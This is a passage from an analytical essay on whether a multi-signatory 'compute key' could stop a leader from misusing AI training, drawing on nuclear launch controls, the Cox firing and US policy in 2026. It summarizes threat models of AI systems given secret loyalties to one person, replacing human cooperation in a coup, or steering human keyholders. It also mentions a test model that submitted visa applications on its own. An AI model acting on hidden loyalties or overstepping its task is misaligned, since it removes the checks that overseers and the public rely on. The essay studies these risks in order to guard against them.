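| Any three of five officials | No | 0.16 |
| Any three of five officials | Yes, up to two people in each post | 0.52 |

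Adding keyholders helps much less when the leader can replace them. Three replaceable officials who must all sign are a weaker obstacle than one official he cannot replace. Under a three-of-five rule, a single round of replacements raises his chance of getting enough signatures from 16 percent to 52 percent (last two rows).

The arithmetic assumes that each official decides independently and with the same probability. Officials read the same newspapers and legal opinions, so their decisions tend to be correlated. Suppose half of all improper demands are flagrant, and each official has a 10 percent chance of complying with them, while the other half are ambiguous, and each official has a 50 percent chance of complying. The average is still 30 percent. But the chance that at least one of five successive appointees signs falls from 0.83 to 0.69, and the chance that three irreplaceable holders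 all sign rises from 0.027 to 0.063. The advantage of irreplaceable holders shrinks but remains large.

The assumption also fails in a way that favors the leader, since he does not choose replacements at random. If the first official has a 30 percent chance of complying and each replacement has a 60 percent chance, because the leader asked around before appointing them, he has a 98 percent chance of getting a signature within five attempts.

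The best-known American case of serial replacement is the dismissal of Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was investigating Watergate. Cox had subpoenaed recordings of White House conversations, and on 20 October 1973 he publicly refused to accept summaries in their place. Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss him. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left office. The solicitor general, Robert Bork, was next in line and signed the letter dismissing Cox that evening.

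If each official had a 30 percent chance of complying, a president would find a willing one among the first three about 66 percent of the time, so the outcome was unremarkable. But the three decisions were not independent, because the two refusals had a common cause. Richardson and Ruckelshaus had both assured senators that they would not interfere with the investigation, but Bork had not. Bork also thought the president was entitled to dismiss Cox and that somebody had to keep the department running.

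The aftermath is more encouraging for supporters of a compute key. The public reaction was so strong that Nixon agreed three days later to hand over recordings he had been withholding. By early November there was a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, whom Nixon could not dismiss without consulting congressional leaders. A federal judge ruled that month that Cox's dismissal had been illegal. Nixon found a compliant official within hours, but the consequences took another ten months to force him from office. Public pressure that slow would do little after a missile launch, but it could make a large difference during a long training run if the public learned about it.

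Nixon was also already in trouble when he had Cox fired, and the other party controlled Congress. A popular president whose party held Congress might face almost no consequences for the same sequence of dismissals.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The most obvious difference between a launch system and a compute key is time. The main argument for sole launch authority, that a president may have only minutes to decide, does not apply to a training run, so a compute key can include delays that would be reckless in a launch system. The difference narrows once a model is trained, because a government can put it to work in seconds. A key that covers training is therefore well suited to checking a leader while the model is being built, but it provides no check afterward unless it also covers the model's use.

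The president commands the people who guard nuclear weapons, but private companies own most of the large AI data centers, and their engineers do not take orders from him. A company can decline a government contract, sue, or publish what the government asked for. In this respect, compute is already better protected against an American president than warheads are. A key could strengthen the companies' position if some of the required signatures were theirs, but a key that only officials controlled would weaken it by making the companies dependent on government approval for their main product.

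A bomb with a PAL needs its code before each use, and nobody can make another bomb from the code. A trained model, however, is a file that people can copy and run on far fewer chips than they needed to train it, including older chips that have no lock. If a president's appointees approved a dangerous model one year and honest keyholders replaced them the next, the new holders could refuse further training but could not recall the copies. Sastry and colleagues add that developers need less computation every year to reach a given level of performance, that a specialized model can be dangerous without much compute, and that companies may learn to split a training run across several smaller data centers. Each of these would let more projects fall below the size the key covered.

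An American key would not control chips made elsewhere, and a president might persuade a friendly government to run a job for him. If the lock were built into every chip that American companies sold, his officials could also refuse to renew licenses for data centers in allied countries. Those governments would then depend on American permission to use their own data centers, as an allied pilot does to use a locked American bomb. Allies would probably demand a signature of their own. As with the Thors, the foreign signer might be the only one a president could neither dismiss nor direct.

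Foreign governments might also check a leader without holding a key. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states already threaten one another's AI projects with sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers, and that any country making a bid for dominance should expect a rival to interfere. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. This check depends on rivals noticing the project and feeling threatened by it, and they may not care about a system that a president uses only against his own citizens. Sabotage also risks war, which withholding a signature does not.

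The last and perhaps most important difference is that the nuclear system relies on people who can refuse. Feaver ranked them above rules and devices. Any president needs officers to pass on his order and crews to carry it out. A leader who wants to seize or keep power illegally needs many more people, including soldiers, police, clerks and engineers, and his plan can fail if enough of them stay at home.

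Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A leader could replace the people whose cooperation he needs with AI systems built to be loyal to him. Someone could also give AI systems secret loyalties that later users would not detect, and a small group might gain exclusive use of systems good at planning, hacking or weapons design. The first of these risks is the closest to the problem of the compute key, because a leader who could replace an official with an AI system that always complies would no longer have to go through successive appointees.

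Hendrycks and colleagues arrive at a similar worry through economics. They expect large numbers of capable AI agents to rival a skilled workforce, which would turn money and chips into labor. Whoever controlled the chips could then get work done that used to require the consent of thousands of employees. They also raise the possibility of an "unshakable totalitarian regime" that rests on AI surveillance. Both papers are about systems more capable and more widely used than any on record, and neither can show how soon a government could do without human cooperation on that scale.

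This argument implies that a compute key would be more valuable but also harder to trust. Developers who wanted an AI system to be loyal to one person would build in that loyalty during training, and keyholders could demand an independent test before they approved the next stage. Davidson and his coauthors want AI systems in government to obey the law rather than an individual official, and a key could make that a condition of approval. But keyholders would need help to review such complicated projects. If they relied on AI to read the applications and recommend decisions, whoever controlled that AI might control the key. A president could appoint honest keyholders and still get the approvals he wanted by choosing the software that advised them.

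### American arrangements in late 2026

The United States has no compute key and no licensing system for training runs. Congress has passed no broad law regulating the development or use of AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), though some states have passed narrower ones. Federal arrangements rest on voluntary promises by companies and on officials who answer to the president.

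The first of them dates from 2 June 2026, when Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order directs agencies to work "collaboratively with the private sector," according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The resulting framework lets companies submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release (Goryachev, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, 2026). This testing comes after training, and companies may skip it.

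On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four commitments. Each company is to monitor its own models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and set up a board committee to receive the reports. The signatories added that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

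The accord is not legally enforceable, and Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Their companies run two of the largest cloud computing businesses. The accord creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

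If the outside auditors later became keyholders, companies that hire their own auditors could usually replace them the next year. The auditors would then protect the public no better than a series of replaceable attorneys general.

The accord restrains the president even less, because it contains no promise by the government about its own projects. Its main value for a compute key is that it is starting to produce the kind of reviewers a key would need. At a meeting on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire the external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first meeting of each board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

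The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is responsible for the government's side of this work. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The president can dismiss any of the six except Vance, who owes his office to running on the president's ticket.

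According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, the Super Intelligence Force reports to the president and his chief of staff and is looking for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that at its first meeting the force commissioned a study of AI risks, including "model control and accountability," but did not discuss new laws or rules. Its first case concerned a test model at Anthropic that had submitted visa applications. Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and similar incidents.

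Such reports would help a future keyholder, who needs to know what the companies are doing before he can judge a request. Until someone has the right to refuse a run, the reports inform the president but give no one a way to restrain him. The force's leader also seems unlikely to refuse much. According to KUNR, Clayton responded to calls for a pause in AI development by saying, "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy."

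The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November to be the department's main contact with Clayton's group and recommend enforcement priorities. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), federal prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks, before they bring charges in matters involving AI. Such coordination is ordinary, but it also lets a few political appointees learn of an investigation into a company while the White House is negotiating with that company.

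In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court made it much harder to create an independent board by law to hold the key, which would once have been the natural answer. Trump had dismissed the two Democratic members of the FTC in March 2025, telling them that their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities." He did not accuse them of misconduct. The law allowed him to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," the same words that had protected the members of the Atomic Energy Commission.

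The Court ruled 6 to 3 that this limit was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the officials "exercise the president's power, not their own," according to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026). In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the result a power "unknown even to the English Crown." The majority left a narrow exception for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power," according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). A board that decided which companies could use their chips and enforced that decision would exercise executive power on almost any reading.

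The Federal Reserve may be another exception. On the same day, the Court declined to let Trump remove one of its governors, Lisa Cook, while her case continued. Mint's *US Supreme Court backs Trump's firing of FTC Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter* reports that the justices cited the bank's "unique historical tradition." A compute board would have no such tradition. Congress could try to put the board inside the Federal Reserve, but economists would then have to judge the safety of AI training runs, and the attempt might endanger the bank's own protection.

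If Congress created a five-member compute board in 2027, with a three-of-five rule and the old protection from removal, a president who disliked its decisions could still dismiss all five members. He could not fill the seats at once, because the law on acting officials does not generally cover members of such boards and the Senate would have to confirm successors. In the meantime, no one could approve anything, which would delay any project of his own and leave every company waiting for him to make nominations. If the law allowed him to act alone in an emergency, his project could go ahead while the companies' projects waited.

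A key that could resist the president would therefore need some holders outside the executive branch. Members of Congress could not easily serve, because the Supreme Court has ruled that Congress may not control officials who carry out the laws. Federal judges have life tenure and already approve search warrants, but they normally decide legal questions on evidence, and judging whether a training run is safe enough is mostly technical forecasting. A state government could require its own approval for data centers on its territory, until Congress or a court overrode it. An allied government could hold a key under a treaty or an executive agreement, though a president might withdraw from either. Companies could hold keys by contract with one another, and the president could not dismiss them, but competitors would then have a say over each other's products.

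Courts might strike down some of these arrangements, and the law creating them would need either the president's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto. The November 2026 elections improved the prospects for such a law only a little. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to investigate the AI companies' dealings with the administration, but an ordinary majority can't override a veto. Cassidy and Swick point out that the administration has already refused to follow some of Congress's directions on defense. If it also refused to follow a compute law, the chips would enforce the threshold only as long as the people who controlled their firmware and public keys chose not to change them.
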